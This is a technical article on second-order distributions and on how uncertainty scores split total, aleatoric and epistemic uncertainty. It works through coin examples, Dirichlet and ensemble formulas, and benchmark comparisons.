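# Measuring epistemic uncertainty from second-order distributions

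## Second-order distributions and the uncertainties read from them

A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over probability distributions. In machine learning, it describes both how likely each outcome is and how reliable those likelihoods are. An ordinary image classifier outputs a single list of class probabilities, such as 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog. A second-order predictor outputs many such lists and gives each a weight. Engineers use those weights to compute an epistemic score, which measures how much the model does not know. When the score is high, the system can abstain, call a human or gather more data. Several scores are in common use, and they sometimes rank the same two predictions differently by uncertainty.

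### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ and tails with probability 1 − θ. Each value of θ gives a first-order distribution, which is an ordinary distribution over outcomes. Someone who does not know θ can describe their belief about it with a second-order distribution, Q, over the values from 0 to 1. With K classes instead of two, θ becomes a list of K probabilities that sum to one, and Q is a distribution over such lists.

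Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use the coin to show that a single forecast leaves out how much is known about the bias. If a laboratory has tested a coin so thoroughly that nobody doubts it is fair, Q puts all its weight on θ = 1/2. If nobody knows anything about a coin, Q can be taken as uniform, so that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The mean prediction for the next toss, which is the average of θ under Q, is 1/2 for both coins.

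The two coins have the same forecast for one toss but different forecasts for two. The tested fair coin gives two heads with probability 1/4. For the stranger's coin the probability is 1/3, because a head on the first toss is evidence that the coin favours heads. After ten heads in a row, the forecast of heads rises to 11/12 for the stranger's coin and stays at 1/2 for the fair coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who insisted that not knowing the chances is a different state of knowledge from knowing that they are equal. Q preserves this distinction, which is lost when Q is reduced to its mean prediction.

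Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is uncertainty due to randomness in the outcome, and it would remain even if one knew the true θ. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is uncertainty about which θ is true, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Total uncertainty (TU) is uncertainty about the outcome from both sources. For the tested coin, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. It is all epistemic in an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who ask whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A reader who knows no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half, as with a coin, but a dictionary would remove all of the uncertainty.

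The stranger's coin is a mixed case. It might have two heads, in which case its tosses involve no randomness, or it might be fair, in which case they are as random as a coin's tosses can be. So a person who does not know θ does not know the aleatoric uncertainty either. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, conclude that any figure for AU computed from Q is an estimate, affected by the epistemic uncertainty from which it is supposed to be separate. They also doubt that AU and EU should add up to TU, although the most popular scores are defined so that they do.

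The line between AU and EU depends on the inputs and the class of models one has chosen, because these determine which uncertainty counts as reducible. Two classes of object may overlap when a classifier is given only their length, but separate cleanly once it is also given their weight, so uncertainty that looked irreducible with one measurement disappears with two. Similarly, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict its fall better than chance. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, go further and call the split a modelling convention.

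Q spreads its weight only over the hypotheses that the modeller allowed, so it normally leaves out uncertainty about whether any of them is right. If none is, Q can be narrow and wrong. For example, a long record of tosses gives an accurate estimate of a coin's bias only if nobody swaps the coin halfway through.

The difference between the tested coin and the stranger's coin matters only when there is an alternative to betting immediately. Someone who can first toss the coin a few more times has a reason to do so with the stranger's coin, but not with the tested one. If they must bet on a single toss right now, the two coins offer the same bet.

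### Representation and quantification

Choosing Q to represent a state of knowledge and choosing a score to quantify it are separate decisions, and recent work treats them that way. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) defines measures of TU, AU and EU as functions that take a second-order distribution and return a non-negative number, with no reference to how the distribution was obtained. The software package *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) builds the representation in one stage and computes numbers from it in another. Gillis and Trappenberg observe that any method that produces a collection of predictions can be combined with any measure that works on such a collection.

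Distinguishing Q from the score computed from it helps diagnose errors. If a system reports low epistemic uncertainty on an input that it then gets wrong, Q may have been too narrow, or Q may have been reasonable and the score may have discarded the relevant part of it. Better training addresses only the first problem. The error may also have been bad luck, since low epistemic uncertainty is compatible with high aleatoric uncertainty.

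Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested how much each choice contributes. They represented the same collection of predictions from one model both as a second-order distribution and as an unweighted set of plausible distributions, so predictive accuracy could not explain any difference. Across 14 benchmarks and six underlying models, neither representation came out ahead under every measure.

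### Where Q comes from

In Bayesian inference, Q comes from a posterior over hypotheses, which is a prior updated on the training data by Bayes' rule. The hypotheses might be, for instance, all settings of a network's weights. For a given input, each hypothesis predicts some θ, and Q gives each value of θ the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that predict it. Nobody can compute this exactly for neural networks, so engineers draw M settings of the weights from an approximate posterior, run the network once with each, and treat the M outputs as equally weighted samples from Q.

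An ensemble also produces a second-order distribution, but a cruder one. Engineers train M networks on the same task from different random starting points, and Q puts weight 1/M on each network's output. If five networks give the positive class probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90, the mean prediction is 0.70 and Q has a spike of weight 1/5 at each of the five values. Training takes a lot of compute, and Wimmer and colleagues note that M is usually between five and ten. So few spikes are likely to miss values of θ that are plausible but not very probable, which harms the estimate of EU most.

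An evidential network skips the collection of models. A single network, in a single pass, outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, the standard parametric family of second-order distributions for classification. It has one positive parameter αₖ per class, and its density at θ is proportional to

θ₁^(α₁−1) · θ₂^(α₂−1) · … · θₖ^(αₖ−1), with k running up to the number of classes K.

The Dirichlet's mean prediction for class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. With two classes, the Dirichlet is the Beta distribution, which is uniform on [0, 1] when both parameters are 1.

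The parameters act as pseudo-counts. As Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) show in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of evidential methods, updating a Dirichlet distribution on new observations gives another Dirichlet, with each αₖ increased by the number of times class k occurred. The parameters (6, 3, 1) and (60, 30, 10) both have the mean prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but α₀ is 10 for the first and 100 for the second. If five new examples arrive, all of the third class, (6, 3, 1) becomes (6, 3, 6), and the probability of the third class rises from 0.1 to 0.4. With the same examples, (60, 30, 10) becomes (60, 30, 15), and the probability rises only to about 0.14. The larger α₀ is, the more concentrated Q is and the less new data changes it.

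To build such a network, one modifies the final outputs of an ordinary classifier. In the version that Ulmer and colleagues describe, αₖ is the exponential of each output, which makes it positive. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), αₖ is a non-negative amount of evidence for class k plus one, so that zero evidence gives a uniform Q. The aim is for an ambiguous image, halfway between two classes, to yield values near (50, 50), which concentrate Q around one half, and for an image unlike anything in training to yield values near (1, 1). Training does not guarantee this. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, prove that in the standard method, with a flexible enough network, a training hyperparameter fixes α₀ regardless of the amount of data.

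### Entropy, total variation distance and credal sets

The entropy of a first-order distribution θ, H(θ) = −Σ θₖ log₂ θₖ, measures in bits how unpredictable a draw from it is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

The total variation distance between two first-order distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For two coins, it is the absolute difference between their biases, so coins with θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.7 are 0.4 apart.

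A credal set is a closed convex set of first-order distributions, all treated as plausible and none weighted above another. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. For a coin, a credal set is an interval of biases. The credal set [0.3, 0.7] is a weaker statement than a uniform Q on [0.3, 0.7], because the uniform Q also implies that θ is as likely to lie below one half as above it.

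### Four beliefs about a coin

Four second-order distributions over a coin's bias show most of the differences between the scores. All four are among the examples Wimmer and colleagues used in their critique of the entropy-based measures.

| Name | Q | Mean prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | uniform on [0, 1] | 0.5 |
| Two-point | half the mass on θ = 0, half on θ = 1 | 0.5 |
| Centred interval | uniform on [0.3, 0.7] | 0.5 |
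| Shifted interval | uniform on [0.45, 0.85] | 0.65 |

The uniform distribution is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. The justification goes back to Laplace's principle of indifference, which gives all values of θ the same weight when there is no reason to favour one. On this view nobody could know less about the coin, so a good score should be highest for the uniform distribution, as Wimmer and colleagues require.

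Using a uniform Q to represent ignorance has a known flaw. Someone who knows nothing about θ presumably also knows nothing about θ², the chance of two heads in a row. But a uniform Q over θ gives a probability of 1/2 that θ² is below 1/4, while a uniform distribution over θ² gives a probability of 1/4. The uniform Q therefore turns ignorance about θ into an opinion about θ². Hüllermeier and Waegeman raise this problem, using the side and volume of a cube instead of a coin, as a reason to doubt that any single distribution can represent a lack of knowledge. Many people who work with credal sets start from the same doubt.

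The two-point distribution describes a coin that has either two heads or two tails, with even odds. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use this belief to argue that the field has no agreed notion of epistemic uncertainty. EU is close to its minimum if it means the number of hypotheses still possible, since only two values of θ are left out of a continuum, but it is at its maximum if it means disagreement among those hypotheses, since the two disagree as much as possible. A third view ties EU to the amount of training data near the input, in which case the shape of Q does not determine EU.

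Wimmer and colleagues favor counting hypotheses, because the owner of this coin already knows a good deal about it, namely that it is deterministic, and one toss will reveal the rest. Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023) lean the other way in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, which shares two authors with the earlier paper. They no longer require EU to peak at the uniform distribution. Instead, they require the even split to have the highest EU among beliefs that allow only deterministic coins.

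The Dirichlet family gives the second camp some support. As both parameters of a two-class Dirichlet shrink from 1 towards 0, the distribution moves from uniform to two-point. If α₀ is interpreted as an amount of evidence, the two-point belief therefore rests on less evidence than the uniform one. Both camps seem partly right. The two-point belief leaves fewer values of θ to rule out, but learning θ would change the forecast more, from one half to 0 or 1.

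Nobody disputes that the centred interval has less epistemic uncertainty than the uniform distribution, since it has the same mean but excludes every bias below 0.3 or above 0.7. The shifted interval has the same width, 0.4, but sits 0.15 higher. This raises the probability of heads to 0.65, which makes a single toss easier to predict, so total uncertainty should be lower. Wimmer and colleagues hold that the two intervals should have equal epistemic uncertainty, because equal widths mean equal knowledge of θ. They add that if position has to count, the centred interval should score higher, because more of its mass lies near one half.

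However, one can argue that, for someone who cares about rare outcomes, the same width represents more uncertainty near the end of the scale than in the middle. Raising the chance of tails from 0.15 to 0.25 increases it by two thirds, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 increases it by less than a quarter.

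## Mutual information and other entropy-based scores

Most work on classification measures epistemic uncertainty with mutual information (MI), the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the first-order distributions. MI is 1 bit for the two-point belief about the coin and about 0.28 bits for the uniform belief. Anyone who uses MI therefore treats the two-point belief as involving more epistemic uncertainty, which is disputed.

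### Splitting the entropy of the mean prediction

Let μ be the mean prediction, so that μₖ is the average of θₖ under Q, and let E[·] stand for an average over Q. The usual measure of total uncertainty is the entropy of μ:

H(μ) = −Σ μₖ log μₖ

The first μₖ in each term equals E[θₖ], and log μₖ is the same for every θ, so the average can move outside the sum:

H(μ) = E[ −Σ θₖ log μₖ ]

If surprise is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability, the bracket holds the average surprise of someone who forecasts μ while the outcomes follow θ. Writing log μₖ as log θₖ − log(θₖ/μₖ) splits it in two:

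H(μ) = E[ −Σ θₖ log θₖ ] + E[ Σ θₖ log(θₖ/μₖ) ]

The first term is the average entropy, E[H(θ)], which measures AU, so the second term is MI. The sum inside the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of θ from μ, KL(θ‖μ), which is the extra surprise from forecasting μ when θ is true. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. MI is therefore the average KL divergence of the first-order distributions from the mean prediction. Base-2 logarithms give MI in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

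The derivation is exact for a Q of any shape. The average entropy is never negative, so MI cannot exceed H(μ), which is at most log₂ K bits for K classes. Wimmer and colleagues accept this mathematics but object to reading the two terms as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### What a label would reveal

MI came into machine learning as a way to choose which inputs a human should label, a problem called active learning. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) looked for the input whose label would, on average, most reduce the entropy of the posterior over the model's parameters. Computing that reduction directly is hard because there may be infinitely many parameters, as in the Gaussian process models they studied, and each candidate input needs a new posterior for every label it might receive.

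Houlsby and colleagues got around this by using the symmetry of MI. The information a label would give about the parameters equals the information the parameters would give about the label, which is H(μ) − E[H(θ)]. Computing this requires only the current posterior and entropies over a handful of classes. The expression is large when the averaged prediction is uncertain but each setting of the parameters gives a confident prediction, which means that the settings disagree. Houlsby and colleagues therefore named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. Choosing inputs by H(μ) alone works badly in classification because it keeps selecting noisy inputs near a decision boundary, whose labels provide little information about the parameters.

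The two calculations match for a coin whose bias θ is uniformly distributed. The density of θ is 1 before any toss, 2θ after a head, and 2(1 − θ) after a tail. The KL divergence of either new density from the uniform density is ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.193 nats, so a toss gives 0.279 bits of information about the bias. The mean prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and the average entropy over all biases is 0.721 bits, so the difference is also 0.279 bits.

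MI came to be used as an epistemic score later. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, credit the aleatoric and epistemic reading to Yarin Gal's 2016 thesis. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, listed MI among the standard measures of an ensemble's spread. Wimmer and colleagues observe that its purpose had changed. In active learning, the aim is to reduce uncertainty about the parameters, while an epistemic score is supposed to describe uncertainty about the outcome. MI is symmetric, so its value is the same in both uses, but how much we would learn from one more label is a different question from how much is unknown.

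### Computing MI from an ensemble

For an ensemble of M equally weighted members, the calculation has four steps:

1. Average the members' probabilities, class by class, to get μ.
2. Compute the entropy of μ.
3. Compute the entropy of each member's output and average the M results.
4. Subtract the average entropy from the entropy of μ.

The result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the M outputs, a standard measure of how far a group of distributions differ.

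Suppose three ensemble members classify an image into three classes and output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The mean prediction is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which has an entropy of 1.522 bits. The members' entropies are 1.157, 1.157 and 1.571 bits, with an average of 1.295. Mutual information (MI) is the difference, 0.227 bits. It also equals the average KL divergence of the members' predictions from the mean, where the individual divergences are 0.265, 0.265 and 0.151 bits. If all three members had output (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the entropy of the mean would still be 1.522 bits, but MI would be zero.

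MI is small when each member's prediction is nearly uniform, even if each assigns its highest probability to a different class. For the outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), it is only 0.014 bits. If each member instead assigns 0.9 to its top class and 0.05 to each of the other two, MI is 1.016 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg count the low score for nearly uniform predictions as an underestimate of epistemic uncertainty. The low score seems right for someone who will use the probabilities, since those predictions never differ by more than 0.1 on any class, but it is misleading for someone who will act only on the top class.

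Alamri and colleagues argue that the 0.227 bits in the first example need not count as epistemic. If an engineer plans to deploy one of the three members but has not decided which, the disagreement between them is uncertainty about the choice of model. If the engineer instead deploys the averaged ensemble as a single predictor, there is no model left to choose, and the same 0.227 bits are part of the 1.522 bits of entropy in its forecast.

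### The formula for a Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution needs no sampling, because the average entropy has an exact formula. Multiplying the Dirichlet density by θₖ gives μₖ times another Dirichlet density, in which αₖ is larger by one. The mean of ln θₖ under a Dirichlet is ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Together, these facts give

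E[θₖ ln θₖ] = μₖ [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)].

Summing over the classes and adding the entropy of the mean yields, in nats,

MI = −Σ μₖ ln μₖ + Σ μₖ ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1), with μₖ = αₖ/α₀.

Malinin and Gales used this formula for their networks, and *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives the derivation. *EUBRL* (2025) applies the formula to a reinforcement learning agent's uncertainty about which state will follow an action.

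For the uniform coin, both parameters are 1, so MI is ln 2 + ψ(2) − ψ(3). The digamma function satisfies ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x, so ψ(2) − ψ(3) = −1/2 and MI is 0.193 nats, as before. For the parameters (6, 3, 1), MI is 0.089 nats. Multiplying the pseudo-counts by ten, to (60, 30, 10), keeps the mean the same and lowers MI to 0.0099 nats. When all the parameters are large, MI is approximately (K − 1)/(2α₀), which gives 0.1 and 0.01 for these two examples.

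### Conflict and ignorance

Applied to the four beliefs about a coin, the decomposition gives these values in bits:

| Belief | Entropy of the mean | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.000 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Two-point | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Centred interval | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| Shifted interval | 0.934 | 0.891 | 0.043 |

Under MI, uncertainty in the uniform belief is mostly aleatoric, even though this belief is supposed to represent complete ignorance. Learning θ exactly from a uniform belief would take infinitely many tosses, but MI, as in active learning, measures only how much the next toss would reveal. One toss reveals little about a bias that could be anything, whereas for the two-point coin it reveals θ exactly.

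The two hypotheses of the two-point belief are as far from the mean of 1/2, in KL divergence, as a coin's bias can be. The uniform belief includes those extremes too, but puts most of its weight on biases that give nearly the same predictions as a fair coin. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that MI measures divergence or conflict more than ignorance. That description fits, but it shows that MI is the wrong measure only to someone who already thinks that epistemic uncertainty means ignorance of θ.

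The two intervals also get slightly different MI scores, although they are equally wide, because a given change in θ affects the KL divergence more when θ is near 0 or 1. Wimmer and colleagues report 0.08 bits for the shifted interval, but direct integration gives 0.043. Their objection that MI is higher for the interval further from one half still holds with the corrected value. This ordering and the low score for the uniform belief both violate axioms they propose.

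Their experiments also produced low scores under ignorance. They trained ensembles of ten networks on small fractions of standard image datasets, and MI was low even where the lack of data had made the predictions poor. MI also barely changed when they shrank images to 3 × 3 pixels and accuracy collapsed. These results don't establish that the score itself is at fault, because ten networks trained in the same way may agree when they should not, which would be a fault in Q. In some tests, a different approximation to the posterior gave much higher MI.

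### Comparing hypotheses with each other

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, raise the opposite objection to MI. They argue that the two-point belief should have the highest epistemic uncertainty, because epistemic uncertainty should depend on how much the predictions differ, not on how many hypotheses remain. They object that MI compares each hypothesis with the mean prediction, as if the mean were the truth. Under the two-point belief, the mean prediction describes a fair coin, which that belief rules out.

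They propose drawing two first-order distributions, θ and θ′, independently from Q and averaging KL(θ‖θ′). This is the expected pairwise KL divergence. The score itself is older, and *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) traces it to work by Malinin in 2019. Writing log(θₖ/θ′ₖ) as log(θₖ/μₖ) + log(μₖ/θ′ₖ) and averaging shows how it relates to MI:

E[KL(θ‖θ′)] = E[KL(θ‖μ)] + E[KL(μ‖θ)]

The first term on the right is MI. The second, which swaps the arguments of the KL divergence, is called reverse mutual information. Neither term can be negative, so pairwise KL is never smaller than MI. Pairwise KL is 0.721 bits for the uniform coin and infinite for the two-point coin, because half of all pairs in the two-point case consist of one coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails.

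The case against using the mean is weaker if the deployed system will forecast with the mean. The expected extra surprise from that forecast is the average of KL(θ‖μ), which is MI. Pairwise KL is the expected extra surprise from forecasting with one hypothesis picked at random.

An infinite score is awkward to compare with a threshold, and Sale and colleagues note that pairwise KL has no naturally interpretable range. A near-zero probability can also inflate pairwise KL without making it infinite. If the first of the three ensemble members above switches to 0.8 for the first class and 0.2 for the second, leaving one chance in a million for the third, pairwise KL rises from 0.46 to 1.46 bits, while MI rises from 0.23 to 0.33. Lowering one in a million to one in a trillion adds another 1.1 bits to pairwise KL and leaves MI at 0.33.

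Gillis and Trappenberg discuss a more stable variant, which averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence over pairs and cannot exceed 1 bit. Its value for the two-point coin is 0.5 bits, because two draws differ half the time. They list the computation for both pairwise scores as proportional to M². However, pairwise KL can be computed in a single pass over the members, because the double sum depends only on the average entropy, the mean prediction and the average logarithm of each class's probability.

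Schweighofer and colleagues compared MI with pairwise KL on images chosen to fool classifiers trained on ImageNet. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unusual image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance. Across four ways of building the ensemble and two sets of images, pairwise KL did better in seven of eight comparisons. Some of the gains were tiny, such as 0.718 against 0.717. The largest, from 0.694 to 0.813, came from an ensemble whose members differed only in their last layer. For that ensemble, the average entropy, which is supposed to measure AU, did slightly better than pairwise KL, at 0.818.

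### Scores that read only the pseudo-count

For a Dirichlet distribution, pairwise KL has a very short formula. It is the average of Σ θₖ ln θₖ minus Σ μₖ E[ln θₖ], and both parts are already available:

E[KL(θ‖θ′)] = Σ μₖ [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(αₖ)] − [ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(α₀)]

The first bracket is 1/αₖ and the second is 1/α₀, by the rule for ψ. Since μₖ/αₖ equals 1/α₀ for every class, the sum is K/α₀ and the total is (K − 1)/α₀ nats, which does not depend on the mean.

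Vacuity, a common score for evidential networks, is K/α₀. In networks that set each αₖ to the evidence for class k plus one, vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs* (2024) describes a simpler score, −α₀. For a fixed number of classes, pairwise KL, vacuity and −α₀ rank Dirichlet predictions in the same order, so swapping one for another cannot improve a detector that uses only the ranking.

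MI can order them differently, as five two-class Dirichlets show. All values except vacuity are in nats, and the last column gives the differential entropy of Q.

| Parameters | Mean | MI | Pairwise KL | Vacuity | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.193 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| (5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.10 | 0.2 | −0.48 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.019 | 0.10 | 0.2 | −9.29 |
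| (10, 10) | 0.50 | 0.024 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.80 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.558 | 5.00 | 10.0 | −6.26 |

The parameters (5, 5) and (9.9, 0.1) have the same pseudo-count, and so the same vacuity and pairwise KL, but MI is less than half as large for the second. MI cannot exceed the entropy of the mean, which is only 0.056 nats for a mean of 0.99. The pair (10, 10) has twice the pseudo-count of (9.9, 0.1), so it is half as uncertain by vacuity and pairwise KL, but more uncertain by MI.

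Whether MI or vacuity gives the better ordering depends on the use. A measure of how much evidence lies behind a prediction should not depend on the mean, as MI does. Vacuity does not depend on the mean, but it ignores whether more evidence could noticeably change the forecast, and it is only as accurate as the pseudo-count that the network outputs. Hofman and colleagues included evidential networks in a benchmark of out-of-distribution detection, the task of distinguishing inputs unlike the training data from ordinary ones. With models trained on ImageNet and tested on photographs of textures and of plants and animals, the evidential networks were among the worst performers. The benchmark tests each network together with an epistemic score, so it cannot show whether the network or the score caused the poor results.

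The pseudo-count α₀ can also be estimated from an ensemble. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) estimates it as K − 1 divided by twice the reverse mutual information of the members, in nats. This gives about 6.3 for the three-member example above. The paper uses the estimate to represent an ensemble of ten networks as a Dirichlet, which a single network then learns to reproduce.

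When scored by reverse mutual information, the stand-in Dirichlets detected unusual images almost exactly as well as the ensemble, with AUROC values within 0.002 on four image datasets. The mean and the pseudo-count therefore preserved nearly everything in the ensemble's disagreement that was useful for this task. The plain entropy of the mean prediction beat reverse mutual information on three of the four datasets, but reverse mutual information did better in machine translation. When Ryabinin and colleagues fed French sentences to an ensemble trained to translate from English, reverse mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.736, while entropy reached 0.250, far worse than chance.

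### The differential entropy of Q

MI and its relatives all work with entropies or divergences of distributions over outcomes. One can instead take the entropy of Q itself, as a density over θ:

h(Q) = −∫ q(θ) ln q(θ) dθ

This is the differential entropy of Q, which measures how widely the belief is spread over possible values of θ. For a coin, it reaches its maximum of zero when Q is uniform. The two beliefs that are uniform on intervals of width 0.4 both score ln 0.4, or −0.92 nats, regardless of where the intervals lie. The two-point belief scores minus infinity because it puts all its weight on two values of θ. Differential entropy ranks that belief lowest of the four, whereas MI and pairwise KL rank it highest.

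*Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs* treats differential entropy as another measure of concentration, on the grounds that it falls as α₀ grows. For symmetric Dirichlets, this is true when the parameters are at least 1, but below 1 differential entropy rises with α₀. As the parameters of a two-class Dirichlet fall from (1, 1) to (0.1, 0.1), differential entropy drops from 0 to −6.26 nats, while all the other scores in the table rise.

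Differential entropy also depends on the parameterization of θ. A uniform belief about a coin's θ has a differential entropy of 0, but the same belief expressed in terms of θ², the chance of two heads, has a differential entropy of −0.31 nats. MI stays the same because it involves only the outcomes. A differential entropy of zero has no special meaning either. With three classes, the flat Dirichlet has a density of 2 and therefore a differential entropy of −0.69 nats.

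Malinin and Gales nevertheless found a case where differential entropy worked and MI failed badly. They trained an evidential network on handwritten digits and tested whether each score could detect characters from other alphabets. Both scores did so almost perfectly on clean images. Malinin and Gales then added heavy noise to the training and test images, which made the digits hard to tell apart. The AUROC of differential entropy fell only from 1.000 to 0.998, but that of MI fell from 0.995 to 0.223, so the network usually assigned higher MI to digits than to the unfamiliar characters.

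The training method probably explains the reversal. It trained the network to output a Dirichlet with a sharp peak at the labelled class for digits, and a flat Dirichlet for unfamiliar inputs. If noise makes a 3 and an 8 indistinguishable, training pulls the Dirichlet for the same input towards two different peaks, and it can cover both only with parameters below 1. Its shape is then close to the two-point belief, which has high MI and very low differential entropy. Ryabinin and colleagues mention that Malinin and Gales later reversed the divergence used in training to avoid such targets with several peaks. If this explanation is right, the network represented noisy digits as a conflict between classes and unfamiliar characters as ignorance, and only differential entropy ranked ignorance higher.

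## Variance-based scores, overall and per class

A classifier may be unsure whether a photograph shows a car or a truck but certain that it does not show a cat. MI gives one number for the whole photograph, so it does not identify the classes in doubt. Duan, Caffo and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* to argue for variance, which gives a score for each class. Adding these scores gives an overall score.

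### Splitting the variance of a class label

Let Yₖ be 1 if the outcome is class k and 0 if it is any other class. If θ is known, Yₖ is like the toss of a coin with bias θₖ, so its variance is θₖ(1 − θₖ). The law of total variance then gives

Var(Yₖ) = E[θₖ(1 − θₖ)] + Var(θₖ)

The first term on the right, the average variance that would remain if we knew θ, measures AU for class k. The second, the variance of θₖ under Q, measures EU. The identity holds because the right-hand side expands to E[θₖ] − E[θₖ²] + E[θₖ²] − μₖ². The E[θₖ²] terms cancel and leave μₖ(1 − μₖ), which is the variance of Yₖ given only the mean prediction.

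For an ensemble, Var(θₖ) is the average squared distance between the members' probabilities for class k and their mean. *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), a study of predictions in Earth science, uses this split for both ensembles and Dirichlet outputs.

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, add up the class values to get an overall score. An earlier paper by Sale and colleagues also lets the user give each class a weight wₖ, for cases where some mistakes cost more than others:

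EU(Q) = Σ wₖ Var(θₖ)

With all weights set to 1, total uncertainty is 1 − Σ μₖ². Var(θₖ) is the expected reduction in squared error from learning θₖ.

The four beliefs about a coin have these values for heads:

| Belief | Var(Y) | E[θ(1 − θ)] | Var(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Two-point | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| Centred interval | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.013 |
| Shifted interval | 0.228 | 0.214 | 0.013 |

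The variances for tails are the same as for heads, so the unweighted sum over both classes doubles the score to 1/6 for the uniform coin and 1/2 for the two-point coin. Variance and MI both score the two-point belief well above the uniform one. But variance, unlike MI, gives the two intervals the same score, because shifting a distribution doesn't change its variance.

For a Dirichlet distribution, the epistemic variance of each class has a short formula:

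Var(θₖ) = μₖ(1 − μₖ)/(α₀ + 1)

A Dirichlet with parameters (6, 3, 1) has variances of 0.022, 0.019 and 0.008 for the three classes, which sum to 0.049. Multiplying the pseudo-counts by ten lowers the sum to 0.005. Duan and colleagues point out that the ratio of aleatoric to epistemic uncertainty equals α₀ for every class. A Dirichlet therefore cannot represent a model that is certain of one class's probability but uncertain how the remainder is split between two others. Toure and Stephens (2026) similarly object in *Not Just How Much, But Where* that two inputs with the same mean and pseudo-count get identical class-wise scores, even if the samples behind them disagree in different ways. An ensemble does not have this restriction. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) keeps the variance scores but replaces the Dirichlet with a more flexible family of distributions.

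### Tests against mutual information

Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on small images of clothing (FashionMNIST) or of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and tested how well each score separated these from images in other datasets. The AUROC values are averages over five runs:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Variance | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (digits) | 0.882 | 0.895 |
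| FashionMNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.959 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.761 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The two scores are nearly equal. The largest gap, 0.013, is smaller than the standard deviation between runs for either score on that dataset. The near-perfect separation in the last row is odd, because CIFAR-10.2 is an attempt to reproduce CIFAR-10 with new images of the same classes. The separation may reflect a difference in image processing, in which case that row is little help in comparing the scores.

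MI has a clearer advantage in later tests. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) used CIFAR-10 and three ways of approximating Q, and found that MI did better than scores derived from two other loss functions. Hofman and colleagues found the same but warn that the ranking may depend on the kind of unfamiliar data.

The main attraction of variance is that it gives each class its own uncertainty score, not that it improves detection. Sale and colleagues show a scan of a cancer patient for which an ensemble had almost no epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then ask experts to label more scans of those two diseases, which a single overall score would not have identified.

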